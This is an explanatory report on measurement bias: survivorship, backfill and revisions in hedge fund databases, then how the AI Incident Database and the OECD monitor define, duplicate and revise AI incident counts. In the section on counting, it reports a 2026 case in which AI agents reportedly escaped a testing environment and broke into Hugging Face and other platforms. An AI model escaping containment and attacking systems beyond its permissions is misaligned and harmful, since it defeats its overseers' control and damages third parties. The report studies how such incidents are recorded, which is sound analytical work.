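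Fund E accounts for a fifth of the returns and earned 10 points a year less than the other funds, so adding it back lowers the average by 2 points. The backfilled returns are a quarter of the total and average 12 points more than the rest, so removing them lowers it by another 3 points.

The 12-month rule would have worked less well. Dropping the first year of all five funds removes two of the five backfilled returns and three genuine ones, and gives an average of 5.5%. The ranking of the funds changes too. Fund D earned 6% in the only year when an investor could have found it in the database, but its average of 13.5% makes it look like the best investment.

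### Database mergers

A vendor that keeps every dead fund in its database can still introduce survivorship bias by merging it with another database. Tremont, an investment firm, bought TASS in 1999 and combined it with its own database. Aggarwal and Jorion (2010), in *Hidden Survivorship in Hedge Fund Returns*, found that about 60% of the funds added to TASS between April 1999 and November 2001 were probably survivors, because only funds still alive on 31 March 1999 were carried over. They estimate the resulting bias at more than 5 percentage points a year.

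For funds transferred from Tremont, returns from before they entered TASS look exactly like backfilled ones, so a researcher who uses listing dates will delete them. Fung and Hsieh objected in 2009 that some of these dates record the merger rather than a manager's decision to list, so the earlier returns may be valid. An individual fund may have reported honestly to Tremont for years, but the average of all the transferred funds is still too high because the dead ones are missing. Aggarwal and Jorion propose a sorting procedure that excludes these histories.

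Database mergers leave traces in the dates when funds were added. Jorion and Schwarz note that TASS added about 20 funds in an ordinary month around 2001, but 203 in January, 164 in September and 209 in December of that year. These jumps would give a researcher who didn't know about the merger reason to investigate those months.

### Missing final returns

A database that keeps a dead fund's record still lacks the months that the fund never reported. In 1997 Tyler Shumway described the same problem in the share-price database of the Center for Research in Security Prices at the University of Chicago. When an exchange delisted a company's shares, the database often lacked the last return, so it left out a loss that shareholders had suffered. Researchers can correct this by finding the final return or substituting a realistic estimate.

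In the example above, suppose fund E stopped reporting before its final losses, and its true return in the fourth year was −27% instead of −12%. The corrected average would then be 3%, not 4%.

Final returns are harder to find for hedge funds, which have no public share price. Aiken, Clifford and Ellis (2013), in *Out of the Dark*, got them from funds of funds, which invest their clients' money in other hedge funds. Since 2004, funds of funds registered with the US securities regulator (SEC) have had to disclose their holdings every quarter, and their filings show how a hedge fund performed after it left the databases. The CFA Institute's digest of *Out of the Dark* (2013) reports that delisted funds returned −0.16% a quarter on average, 1.84 percentage points less than funds that kept reporting. That is a difference of more than 7 points a year. The effect on a whole database's average is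 smaller, because only some of its funds have delisted at any time.

Agarwal and colleagues used compulsory filings to follow the share portfolios of 187 fund companies that had stopped reporting. Their market-adjusted returns fell by 0.28 points a month. Of the 119 companies that gave a reason for leaving, 112 gave one that suggested trouble, such as liquidation. The true fall may be larger, since a company whose portfolio shrinks far enough no longer has to file.

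Hodder, Jackwerth and Kolokolova (2014), in *Recovering Delisting Returns of Hedge Funds*, estimated the unreported returns of delisted hedge funds from the returns of funds of funds that held them. If a fund of funds holds three hedge funds in equal amounts and gains 2% in a month, and two of the three report gains of 4% and 5%, the third must have lost 3%. In practice they had to estimate the holdings too. They found that the average return just after delisting did not differ significantly from the average monthly return of live funds. A 2008 draft of the same study, which Agarwal and colleagues quote, had estimated it at −1.86%.

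These results are hard to reconcile. A failing fund's losses may not appear within one month of delisting, whereas Aiken and colleagues could follow most delisted funds for at least two quarters. Agarwal and colleagues also suspect that funds of funds withdraw from a failing fund before or shortly after it disappears from the databases. If so, the returns of funds of funds would miss some of the worst outcomes.

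### Reweighting the funds that remain

Jenke ter Horst and Marno Verbeek took a different approach in 2007 and corrected for missing funds using one commercial database alone. They were mainly concerned with studies that rank funds by past returns and then look at how they do next, which is possible only for funds that stay in the database. Their method first estimates how the probability of staying depends on a fund's past returns and other characteristics. It then gives each remaining fund a weight:

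weight = average probability of staying ÷ this fund's probability of staying

A fund that was unlikely to stay gets a large weight, because it has to stand in for similar funds that left.

In a hypothetical example, 100 funds have good past returns and 100 have poor ones. The next year, 90% of the good funds stay and earn 8%, while 60% of the poor funds stay and earn 2%. The 150 remaining funds average 5.6%. Dividing the average probability of staying, 75%, by each group's own probability gives each good fund a weight of about 0.83 (0.75 ÷ 0.9) and each poor fund a weight of 1.25 (0.75 ÷ 0.6). With these weights, the two groups count as 75 funds each, and the average falls to 5%.

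This is the right answer if the poor funds that left also earned 2%. If they lost 3%, the true average of all 200 funds was 4%, and the weights would not show the difference. The method assumes that a fund that leaves performs about as well afterwards as a fund with the same recorded history that stays, which is doubtful if managers leave because they know losses are coming. It also fails for any group in which every fund has left, because no funds remain to be weighted, and it provides no information about funds that never reported.

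### Revised histories

All of these corrections treat recorded returns as fixed, but managers can change them later. In *Change You Can Believe In?*, Patton, Ramadorai and Streatfield (2012) took 40 snapshots of fund databases from July 2007 to May 2011 and compared each fund's monthly returns in each snapshot with those in the previous one. They counted a deletion if an old return had disappeared, an addition if a return had appeared for a month that the previous snapshot should already have included, and a revision if a return had changed by at least 0.01 points.

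In a summary also titled *Change You Can Believe In?*, Patton (2016) gives the published version's figures for 12,128 funds. About 45% had revised at least one past return, and about 21% had changed one by at least one percentage point, although the average monthly return was only 0.62%. Obvious errors, such as a wrong sign or swapped digits, explained less than 2% of the revisions. Some assets are hard to price, so a manager may reasonably correct a recent estimate, but almost half of the revisions concerned returns more than a year old.

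Downward revisions were more common and larger than upward ones. The 2012 draft describes an anonymous fund that reported a double-digit gain in late 2008, when most funds were struggling. A few months later, the fund changed the gain to a large loss. Someone who downloaded the database during those months would have seen the fund as one of the best performers of the crisis. More revisions and poor returns followed, and the fund closed in 2009.

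The pattern could reflect dishonesty, but Patton and colleagues also consider more ordinary explanations. A new auditor may insist on a fresh valuation. Many managers earn a performance fee only when the fund rises above its previous peak, so lowering past returns lowers that peak and can let them collect fees sooner.

The remedy is to keep the snapshots, which show what an investor could have known at the time. They also let researchers treat a revision as a warning. Funds that had never revised their returns went on to earn about 0.3 percentage points a month more than funds that had, or 3.6 points a year. This difference between the two groups does not measure how much revisions distort the average.

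Which copy of a database is best depends on the purpose. An early snapshot contains fewer backfilled years but more returns that managers will later revise downward. It may also lack some of the most recent poor returns. Aragon and Nanda (2017), in *Strategic Delays and Clustering in Hedge Fund Reported Returns*, found that managers report poor months late and sometimes release them together with a better month.

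### Funds that never report

Correcting the records in a database gives researchers no information about funds that were never in it. Two studies published in 2013 used different methods to observe those funds and reached different conclusions.

Aiken and colleagues again used the filings of funds of funds. According to the CFA Institute, they collected 10,126 quarterly returns from 1,445 hedge funds for 2004 to 2009, and about half of the returns were missing from all five of the major databases they checked. They then compared the funds' alpha, the part of a return not explained by exposure to general market risks. Funds in the databases had an alpha of 0.72% to 1.20% a quarter, depending on the method, while the other funds had an alpha of 0.05%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This difference of roughly 3 to 4.5 percentage points a year suggests that much of the skill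 researchers had found in hedge funds was due to which funds reported to the databases.

Agarwal and colleagues used Form 13F, a quarterly list of shareholdings that US law requires from institutions managing more than $100 million in listed securities. They compared 366 hedge fund companies that had ever reported to a database with 554 that never had, and left out 279 whose status was unclear. The reporting companies did better, but only by about 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points a month on average, or less than one point a year. The difference was statistically significant only on the measure that compares each share with similar shares. They suggest that the best and the worst funds both stay out of the databases, so their absences largely cancel out.

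The two studies measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues used Form 13F, which shows the shares that a company owned at the end of a quarter. It leaves out bonds, bets on falling prices, fees and any trade that began and ended within the quarter. Among companies that reported to the databases, the returns on these shareholdings had an average correlation of only 0.54 with the returns in the databases. If non-reporting funds mostly lost money on bonds or through high fees, Agarwal and colleagues would have missed it. Aiken and colleagues had the considerable advantage of seeing the returns that an actual investor received. But they had them only for hedge funds that some registered fund of funds had chosen, and nobody knows how well those represent the rest. The studies also cover different periods, with the 13F data running from 1980 to 2008.

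Later evidence points the other way. Since 2012, large American hedge funds have had to report their returns confidentially to regulators on Form PF. Barth and colleagues used these filings for 2013 to 2016 and found that funds outside the public databases had a total size-weighted return of 29%, compared with 10% for funds inside them. Average alpha was almost 7.5 percentage points a year higher for the funds outside. A later version of the study found smaller differences, of 5.3 points for the mean and 2.8 for the median, according to *What Do We Know About Institutional-Quality Hedge Funds?* (Brown, Lundblad and Volckmann, 2025).

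Without access to Form PF, Brown and colleagues listed 649 managers with at least $1 billion in hedge funds and found that 178 of them, more than a quarter, were missing from the commercial databases. They obtained returns from PivotalPath, a company that collects its own data on hedge funds. Funds that appeared only in PivotalPath's data had an alpha of 6.9% a year, compared with 2.6% for funds that appeared only in the commercial databases. Adding the PivotalPath funds raised the average alpha of the whole sample by just 0.4 percentage points, because many good funds were already in both sources.

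Their work also shows that the number of entries in a database can be a poor measure of how many funds it covers. They count two main hedge funds at Bridgewater, one of the largest managers, but the commercial databases contain a total of 29 Bridgewater entries. Some are versions of the same fund, and others are apparently vehicles for a single client. A database can therefore hold thousands of entries and still lack many of the funds that a large investor would consider.

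Size probably explains part of the conflict between the older and newer results. Form PF gives returns only for large funds, and Barth and colleagues weighted their totals by assets, so a few very big funds count heavily. Such funds can find investors without a database. The non-reporting funds that Aiken and colleagues observed may have included many smaller ones with returns too poor to advertise. But size cannot be the whole explanation. In *Exploring Uncharted Territories of the Hedge Fund Industry*, Edelman, Fung and Hsieh (2012) studied only the largest management companies, which ran more than half of the industry's assets, and found that reporting and non-reporting companies were broadly similar. They differed most in how much they had invested in credit markets, so the results may also depend on which investments did well in the years studied.

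## What counts as an incident, and how far the definition moves the total

People who count AI incidents have no agreed unit, whereas hedge fund researchers at least agree on what a fund is. In the 2026 count by Mengesha and colleagues, the OECD's monitor (AIM) has 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) has 1,460 incidents. AIM's total is about ten times AIID's, or about six times without the hazards. The gap depends partly on what each database accepts and partly on its rules for deciding when two articles describe the same event.

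### Two routes into a database

Atherton and McGregor define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and involves an AI system. The OECD definition covers any event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. These are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

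The two definitions treat near misses differently. The AIID has an entry for Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which Paeth and colleagues give as an example of near harm. Under the OECD's definitions, an event that could have caused harm but didn't is a hazard. So neither 9,218 nor 14,530 is a count of quite the same kinds of event as the AIID's 1,460.

| Step | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
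| Definition | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) |
| Source | Articles, court filings and posts that people submit | News articles from the platform Event Registry |
| Screening | Human editors | Language models |
| Grouping | Editors search for an existing entry on the same event | Software finds similar entries, and a language model decides whether they match |
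| Late articles | Editors add them to the original entry | After four days, they are likely to become a separate entry |

Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions, or 84%. An unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. If some of the 123 stopped submitting, the number of new entries could fall even while AI systems did as much harm as before.

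AIM is almost entirely automated. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one checks and labels the rest. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label, so an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles by different outlets. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and it is still reclassifying entries from before November 2024. On its front page, the OECD calls AIM an "automated media discourse monitor", which fairly describes what it counts.

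### The editors' tests

AIID editors require five things of a submission: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. Atherton and McGregor's guide explains how to apply each of these tests, three of which rule out much AI news.

Something counts as an incident only if an editor can say what happened, to whom and in what setting. Forecasts and general criticism of a technology don't count, and neither do most claims that a type of harm is widespread.

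Under the "but-for" test of causation, editors exclude a case if the particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. AI need not be the only cause or even the main one. If a company's AI programme exposes employees' data because somebody set ordinary file permissions badly, editors leave the case out even though headlines will mention AI, because the AI system did not contribute to the exposure.

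The harm must also go beyond ordinary friction. Thousands of people who cannot reach a chatbot during an outage do not make an incident unless something more serious follows. The bar is still fairly low, since a court filing that lawyers had to correct or an unjustified account suspension may qualify. (Laws that compel companies to report incidents often set a much higher one.)

The AIID's editors decide whether to count a near miss by looking at what prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, they count the incident. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, they usually don't, because the safeguard worked as designed. This is reasonable for a record of harm, but it leaves the AIID with little evidence of how often systems go wrong and their own safeguards stop them.

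One day's entries in AIM give some idea of how much these tests exclude. The table shows the results of applying the AIID's rules to the summaries of the ten entries that the OECD's front page listed for 10 November 2026.

| Subject of the entry | AIM's label | Probable result under the AIID's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fake influencers advertise goods that don't exist (Serbia) | Incident | Issue, because the summary identifies no specific event |
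| Fraudsters imitate the writing style of hacked WhatsApp users (Türkiye) | Incident | Incident |
| Qantas cuts 850 jobs and outsources the work (Australia) | Incident | Out, because outsourcing might have cut the jobs anyway |
| Microsoft lobbies against a ban on Chinese components (US) | Hazard | Out |
| Western officials worry about automated ports (China) | Hazard | Issue at most |
| Man forges a £154 million takeover bid with ChatGPT (UK) | Incident | Incident |
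| Official uploads 189 people's photos to ChatGPT (South Korea) | Incident | Doubtful, because the AI only received the data |
| Ombudsman opposes automated disability reviews (Bulgaria) | Hazard | Issue |
| Employment chief forecasts 800,000 lost jobs (Germany) | Hazard | Out |
| Government creates a regulator after a breach in June (Australia) | Incident | Another report on the June incident |

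AIM lists six of these ten entries as incidents and four as hazards. An AIID editor would probably create two new incidents from them, or three at most. An editor with the full articles might decide differently, and ten entries are a tiny sample. If the same proportion held for all 14,530 of AIM's entries, between 2,900 and 4,400 would qualify, which is still two or three times the AIID's total. Incidents that nobody submitted to the AIID and repeated entries in AIM would explain some of the remaining gap.

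### Issues and variants

The AIID did not always have a place for the cases it rejects. By late 2022 it had more than 300 incidents and a backlog of submissions that did not meet its definition (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). In a blog post about adding a place for them, McGregor and colleagues give three examples of such submissions. One was a report that China had developed an AI "prosecutor", which had not yet harmed anyone as far as the editors knew. Another warned of deepfakes in online relationships but cited no specific case. The third described research in which small alterations to street signs fooled image-recognition software, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

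They created a second category for such reports, the issue, which is an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. The idea came from computer security, where a public list of software vulnerabilities is kept separate from any record of break-ins. An issue resembles an OECD hazard, and Paeth and colleagues plan to align the two terms. But the OECD includes hazards in its front-page total, while the AIID excludes issues from its incident count, so the same warning can raise the OECD's total without changing the AIID's.

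A harder case in the backlog involved at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors held these back until they knew of a Palestinian whom the system had misidentified. They recognised that the system's existence could itself count as a violation of privacy, but the but-for test would then be hard to pass, because human guards might impose the same harms without the software.

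The editors applied their rules consistently, but the rules favour institutions that keep their records closed. The operator of a checkpoint, for example, is best placed to discover a misidentification but has little reason to publish it. The but-for test, which counts only harm that would not have happened without the software, also excludes much of the harm that occurs when software takes over a task people were already doing badly.

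If somebody released a list of every misidentification at the same checkpoint, editors working by hand could not keep up with recording each as a separate incident. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed a second new category, the variant, which is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. A variant goes under the original incident, with its own number after a decimal point. The researchers also hoped to collect large sets of inputs that had produced harmful outputs, which developers could use to test new systems.

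When editors file repeated failures as variants of one incident, the repeats don't add to the incident count, however many there are. Atherton and McGregor now let editors create a separate incident if grouping would hide differences between the people, places or official responses involved. They also allow one entry for an organised campaign, such as a run of political deepfakes, and another for a notable episode within it, even when both rely on the same article. Two careful editors could therefore reach different totals from the same events.

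### One event in eleven entries

AIM more often has the opposite problem, several entries for a single event, partly because its software stops adding articles to an entry after four days. Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian on a Monday. Articles from that week go into one entry. When the pedestrian sues three weeks later, Event Registry groups the articles about the lawsuit as a new event. AIM's software looks up the ten entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether any of them match. If the model treats the lawsuit as new, the crash has two entries, and a trial the next year may add a third. AIID editors, by contrast, have instructions to attach lawsuits, recalls and apologies to the original incident.

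In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Incident Database has one entry on the break-in, *Incident 1604*, which contains 12 reports. The OECD's AIM has at least eleven entries on it, dated 21 July to 6 September. The earliest is *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

The four-day window explains only some of the repetition. Two entries are dated 28 July, and another is dated 25 July, only four days after the first. In those cases the software must have failed to match articles about the same event, perhaps because the summaries emphasised different details. The summaries also conflict on when the attack happened. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates it to 11 to 13 July, while the OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering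 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates it to 22 July.

Several of the later OECD entries mix the break-in with other matters. *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) is mainly about the company's response. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) also covers models from Meta and Anthropic, and *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) adds the takeover of a German programming site. Simply deleting these entries would not correct the count, because some may be the only record of a different event.

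One could also argue that a single entry is too few. METR, a research institute that tests AI models, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents also breached four other platforms, according to one of the 28 July entries, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026). The total could therefore be one, five or roughly 700, depending on whether one counts the whole event, each platform breached or each agent that attacked Hugging Face.

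One is the most useful count for an engineer trying to prevent a repeat, because the breaches had a common origin. Five would suit an insurer with five claims to pay. Seven hundred describes the size of the attack, and adding it to a list of separate failures would be misleading. Eleven is the hardest to defend, since it depends mostly on how long the story stayed in the news. Counting AIM's entries by company gives a famous failure far more weight than an obscure one that did equal damage.

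### One entry for thousands of harms

*Incident 2* in the AIID involved a warehouse robot in New Jersey that punctured a can of bear repellent, sending 24 Amazon workers to hospital. It counts as one incident, just as it would if only one person had been hurt. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, use it to explain how several news reports can belong to one incident. Their copy of the database had 3,805 reports for 815 incidents, so counting reports would have made the total almost five times as high. Editors match reports to incidents by hand, which Russo and colleagues warn may lead to inconsistent decisions. They built software that suggests likely matches, but editors still decide where one event ends and the next begins.

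The difference between the number of entries and the number of harms can be far larger than this. Mengesha and colleagues studied chatbots and self-harm in the United States. They searched both AIM and the AIID, and estimated how many harms the matching AIID entries described.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | × 5,000–55,000 |
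| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| AIM cases left after cleaning | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations in the US | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |

Six of the twelve AIID entries for 2025 concern individual people. Three report safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers, and three are composites, which describe a pattern across many cases. Two of the composites account for nearly all the harms. One is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that appeared to promote self-harm and other dangers.

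Under the rules Atherton and McGregor published in October 2026, test failures and aggregate claims normally do not count as incidents. Editors can make exceptions, but a strict editor might keep only the six individual cases. That would halve the number of entries and remove almost all of the recorded harm.

Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composites from AIM's 77 entries for 2025 on suicides linked to chatbots, and only three were left. If AIM's full total of 9,218 incidents fell in the same proportion, it would be about 360, a quarter of the AIID's total. The actual drop would almost certainly be smaller, because suicides linked to chatbots lead to an unusual number of lawsuits and commentaries. But the example makes it hard to treat AIM's larger total as evidence that it has found more separate incidents.

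Duplication also varied by year. AIM had eight entries for each distinct case in 2024 and about 26 in 2025. These figures rest on only four cases, but they suggest that the bias may not be stable enough to cancel out when comparing years.

### Whose harms get recorded

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of 1,331 incidents involving children, took 1,143 of them (86%) from AIM, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AIID. The researchers excluded duplicates, but they caution that the databases may still list related events separately.

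Sexualised images and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the incidents, a third of the total, while addiction or compulsive use accounts for 79. The researchers do not conclude from this that sexual harm is more common, because slow harms such as dependence rarely produce an event to report.

Even when a slow harm enters the record, its classification may hide it. In one case, a fourteen-year-old had a relationship with a chatbot character for several months before dying by suicide. The researchers coded the direct harm as loss of life and recorded the months of dependence only under the cause of the failure, so the count of psychological harms excludes it.

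Evidence about language is weaker. All three of the study's databases rely mainly on English-language reporting, but the researchers could not measure the imbalance because they did not record the country of each incident. AIM may have less of this skew than the AIID. Its ten entries for 10 November came from nine countries, and only four of the entries were from mainly English-speaking countries. But a feed that covers many countries can still miss most of the incidents in each.

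Whether a harm is recorded also depends on money and legal help. Mengesha and colleagues think cases of algorithmic bias have a moderate chance of being recorded when victims go to court, and a low chance when nobody can afford to sue. Diffuse harms are sometimes recorded. Paeth and colleagues cite an AIID entry about YouTube, which reportedly recommended videos alleging election fraud most heavily to viewers who already doubted the result. The editors included the entry because of the possible damage to society, although it is unclear whether any single viewer was harmed.

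Changes in journalists' interests also affect which harms are visible. Chen and colleagues found that robots and self-driving cars were prominent in the AIID's reports from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then declined, while predictive policing and other uses with wider social effects received more attention, and reports about ChatGPT surged in 2023. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to a shift in what journalists cared about, though it might instead mean that robots had become safer.

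### The case for strict screening

Atherton and McGregor warn against defining incidents too narrowly or too broadly. Editors would lose wrongful suspensions and narrowly avoided crashes if they required severe injury, but accepting every software defect would force readers who want to learn from past harm to search through thousands of minor faults. They ask for at least one source that clearly supports the date, the system, the harm and how it came about. The entry should also make sense to a reader who has never heard of the town or the company.

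The Hugging Face break-in supports their argument. AIM's summaries give different dates for it. The AIID's editor, Atherton, settled on 11 July, explained that the date was inferred from Hugging Face's own account, and added a chronology that runs to late September. That one entry is much more useful for understanding the break-in than AIM's eleven.

AIM can add a warning within days, before anyone has been hurt, and it does not depend on volunteers to notice stories in languages such as Bulgarian. Mengesha and colleagues regard the two databases as complementary for that reason.

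AIID editors check that each entry matches its sources, but they do not rule on whether every allegation is true. This strict screening improves the entries they have, but it takes time they could have spent looking for others. A researcher can learn a lot from 1,460 well-documented cases but cannot tell from them how many more would have passed the same checks if someone had submitted them.

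## Late additions and revised totals in incident databases

Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) keep adding incidents from past years, so the totals for those years keep changing. A difference between two years' totals therefore partly reflects how long the editors have had to work on each year.

### Three dates for one incident

An incident has three dates: when it happened, when somebody reported it publicly, and when the editors added it. Atherton describes the case of a Colorado man who died by suicide in November 2025. A lawsuit in January 2026 alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his suicidal thinking, and the editors added the case between February and April. It belongs to the total for 2025, but nobody could have counted it at the end of that year.

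How soon an incident is reported depends on victims, courts and journalists, and the editors can then take a long time to add it, even if it made the news at once. In April and May 2025 they added entries on a series of manipulated videos of African politicians, some from 2023. Atherton calls the database's archive "a lagging indicator" and explains that many such cases were public when they happened but that the database had lacked the resources to record them.

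The table sorts three batches of new entries by the year of the incident, using the dates in Atherton's lists.

| Added to the AIID | New entries | From 2026 | From 2025 | From 2024 | Older | No date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 13 | 82 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 62 | 33 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 91 | 41 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

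The newest year is the least complete because its incidents have had the least time to be reported. At the end of January 2026, an incident from January 2025 was about a year old, while one from late December was only about a month old. Of the 74 incidents from 2025 that the editors added over the next six months, 31 had happened in the last quarter of the year.

But 24 of the 74 had happened in the first half of 2025, so waiting a few months does not make the total complete. Some incidents take years to enter the database. A political deepfake from the February 2020 Delhi election entered almost six years later, and a British case about a betting company that profiled a recovering gambler is dated 2017 and entered in 2026.

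### Searching backwards

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020, so its coverage of early years depends on retrospective Google searches. According to the AIID, the search keywords came from links that two researchers, Roman Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson, had already gathered. The research assistant who ran the searches also added incidents that turned up along the way, and left out results that were hypothetical or academic, or that had caused no real harm.

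This method favours famous cases. To be included, a minor story from 2013 had to stay online for years, match one of the keywords and appear in the first three pages of results, while one from 2025 needed only one contributor to notice it the week it was published. The early rule about real harm may also have excluded some near misses that editors would accept now.

Incident counts for early years are probably too low, which exaggerates long-run growth. In the 2024 AI Index, Stanford HAI reported that incidents had grown more than twentyfold since 2013, to 123 in 2023. That implies at most about six incidents in 2013. Adding six more for that year would reduce the growth to about tenfold. Stanford HAI warns that earlier incidents may be underreported.

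### The same year in successive editions

Each spring, the AI Index reports an incident total for the previous year. The table compares successive editions. The totals of 93 and 149 do not appear in Stanford HAI's text, but they can be calculated from the percentage increases it gave.

| Edition | Database | Newest year covered | Total for that year | Total for the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
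| 2023 | AIAAIC | 2021 | 260 | – |
| 2024 | AIID | 2023 | 123 | 93 |
| 2025 | AIID | 2024 | 233 | 149 |
| 2026 | AIID | 2025 | 362 | 233 |

The 2023 total in Stanford HAI's AI Index rose from 123 incidents in the 2024 edition to 149 in the 2025 edition, an increase of 21%. The 2025 edition compared this revised total with the new total for 2024, 233, and reported an increase of 56.4%. But the 2023 total included an extra year of late additions. Comparing the first published totals, 123 and 233, gives an increase of 89%.

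The 2026 edition, by contrast, gives the same total for 2024 that was first published a year earlier, 233. Stanford HAI probably reused the old figure, since Atherton's lists for April and May 2025 and for November 2025 to January 2026 alone contain 18 incidents from 2024. Deletions could in principle have offset the additions.

Leaving the 18 late additions out of the 2024 total makes the comparison with 2025 fairer, because the 2025 total was also taken before late additions. The 55% increase, from 233 incidents to 362, is about right if the editors worked at the same pace in both years and Stanford HAI copied the data at about the same time of year. Including the late additions would raise the 2024 total to 251 and reduce the increase to 44%.

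Growth slowed from 89% to 55% when calculated from the first published totals. The increases published in the two editions, 56% and then 55%, make growth look steady, but they are not comparable with each other.

Other publications use different copies of the database. Booth (2026), in TIME in January, reported that incidents grew 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The AI Index totals for those years, 93 and 233, give an average of 58%. Rounding may explain some of the gap, but Booth's figure would also be lower if the editors had since added proportionally more incidents to 2022 than to 2024.

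The change of database between the 2023 and 2024 editions matters even more. *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023), a chapter of the 2023 edition, used the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Joining its 260 cases for 2021 to the AIID's 93 for 2022 would produce a spurious fall of 64%. The chapter left out 2022 because new cases in the repository go through lengthy vetting. This avoids publishing a very incomplete count, but readers have to wait longer for that year's figure.

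Copies of the series can also go out of date. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) still carried data from April 2025 when its page was archived in March 2026. The data come from the AIID, although the word "controversies" in the title suits the AIAAIC repository better. A reader needs to know when the data were copied to tell how much time the editors had to add incidents.

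### Scaling up the newest total

Insurers and epidemiologists have to estimate totals before all the reports are in. Some drivers who have an accident during a year won't have filed a claim by the end of it, and some people who fell ill last week are not yet in the official figures. Insurers and epidemiologists usually measure how much earlier totals grew after the first count, then scale up the newest total in the same proportion. Insurers call one version of this the chain-ladder method.

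The next table shows how it works with invented counts of incidents from three successive years.

| Year of the incidents | First count | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 120 | 126 |
| B | 150 | 180 | |
| C | 200 | | |

In the year after the first count, the combined total for A and B grew from 250 to 300, a factor of 1.2. A's total then grew from 120 to 126, a factor of 1.05. The estimate for B is therefore 180 × 1.05 = 189, and the estimate for C is 200 × 1.2 × 1.05 = 252.

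Comparing the latest available totals for B and C, 180 and 200, gives growth of 11%. The estimates give 33%, and so do the first counts of 150 and 200. If delays are stable, comparing first counts gives the right growth rate without correction, but estimating the final number still requires it.

The AI Index supplies only one usable factor, from the two totals for 2023:

estimated total for 2025 = 362 × (149 ÷ 123) ≈ 439

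This is an estimate of what the database will contain about a year after the first count. It does not include incidents that no one will ever report or submit. Scaling up both years leaves the increase at 55%, whereas comparing 439 with the uncorrected 233 for 2024 would overstate it as 88%.

Stanford HAI's 2026 edition counted 362 AIID incidents for 2025 but doesn't state when it copied the data. A link to the OECD's data in the same chapter covers the period up to 2 February 2026. If Stanford HAI copied the AIID's data at about that time, the 74 later additions had raised the total for 2025 to about 436 by the end of July. If it copied the data later and the 362 already included everything added up to April, the total at the end of July was 403.

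The correction was in the right direction but may prove too small, since the 2025 total would have grown 20% in six months, while the 2023 total grew 21% in about a year. The AI Incident Database has since published a roundup for August to October, which probably includes more incidents from 2025.

### When the delay changes

The method assumes that the newest year's count will grow at the same rate as earlier ones, but the AIID's record gives little reason to expect this. Surfshark (2023), a privacy software company, found 91 incidents for 2022 in the database in May 2023. The 2024 edition of the AI Index implies 93, only 2% more. Applying that factor to 362 gives 370 instead of 439. The two factors cover different periods, and some late cases from 2022 had presumably arrived before May, but a gap this wide shows how much the estimate depends on which earlier year the analyst picks.

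Clearing a backlog shortens the delay before incidents enter a database, so a correction based on the earlier delay overestimates the total. Suppose that 400 incidents from each of two years will eventually enter a database. The first count usually includes 80% of them, or 320, so the correction multiplies it by 1.25. Before the second year's count, volunteers work through the waiting submissions, and the count includes 95%, or 380. The first count rises 19% from one year to the next although the eventual totals are equal, and the correction turns 380 into 475, 75 too many.

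If the volunteers clear the backlog after the first count, the total for that year grows by more than usual. An analyst who scales up the next year's first count by the same factor will overestimate that year's total.

The AIID's editors also often search for old incidents, which has a similar effect. From February to April 2026, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in southeastern Europe for cases the database had missed. Seven of the ten 2024 incidents added in those months came from Croatia and Bulgaria, and all seven involved manipulated videos or advertisements. Most of that quarter's revision to the 2024 total therefore resulted from one editor's choice of where to look. Anyone who based a correction on that revision would be assuming that someone will make an equally productive search every year.

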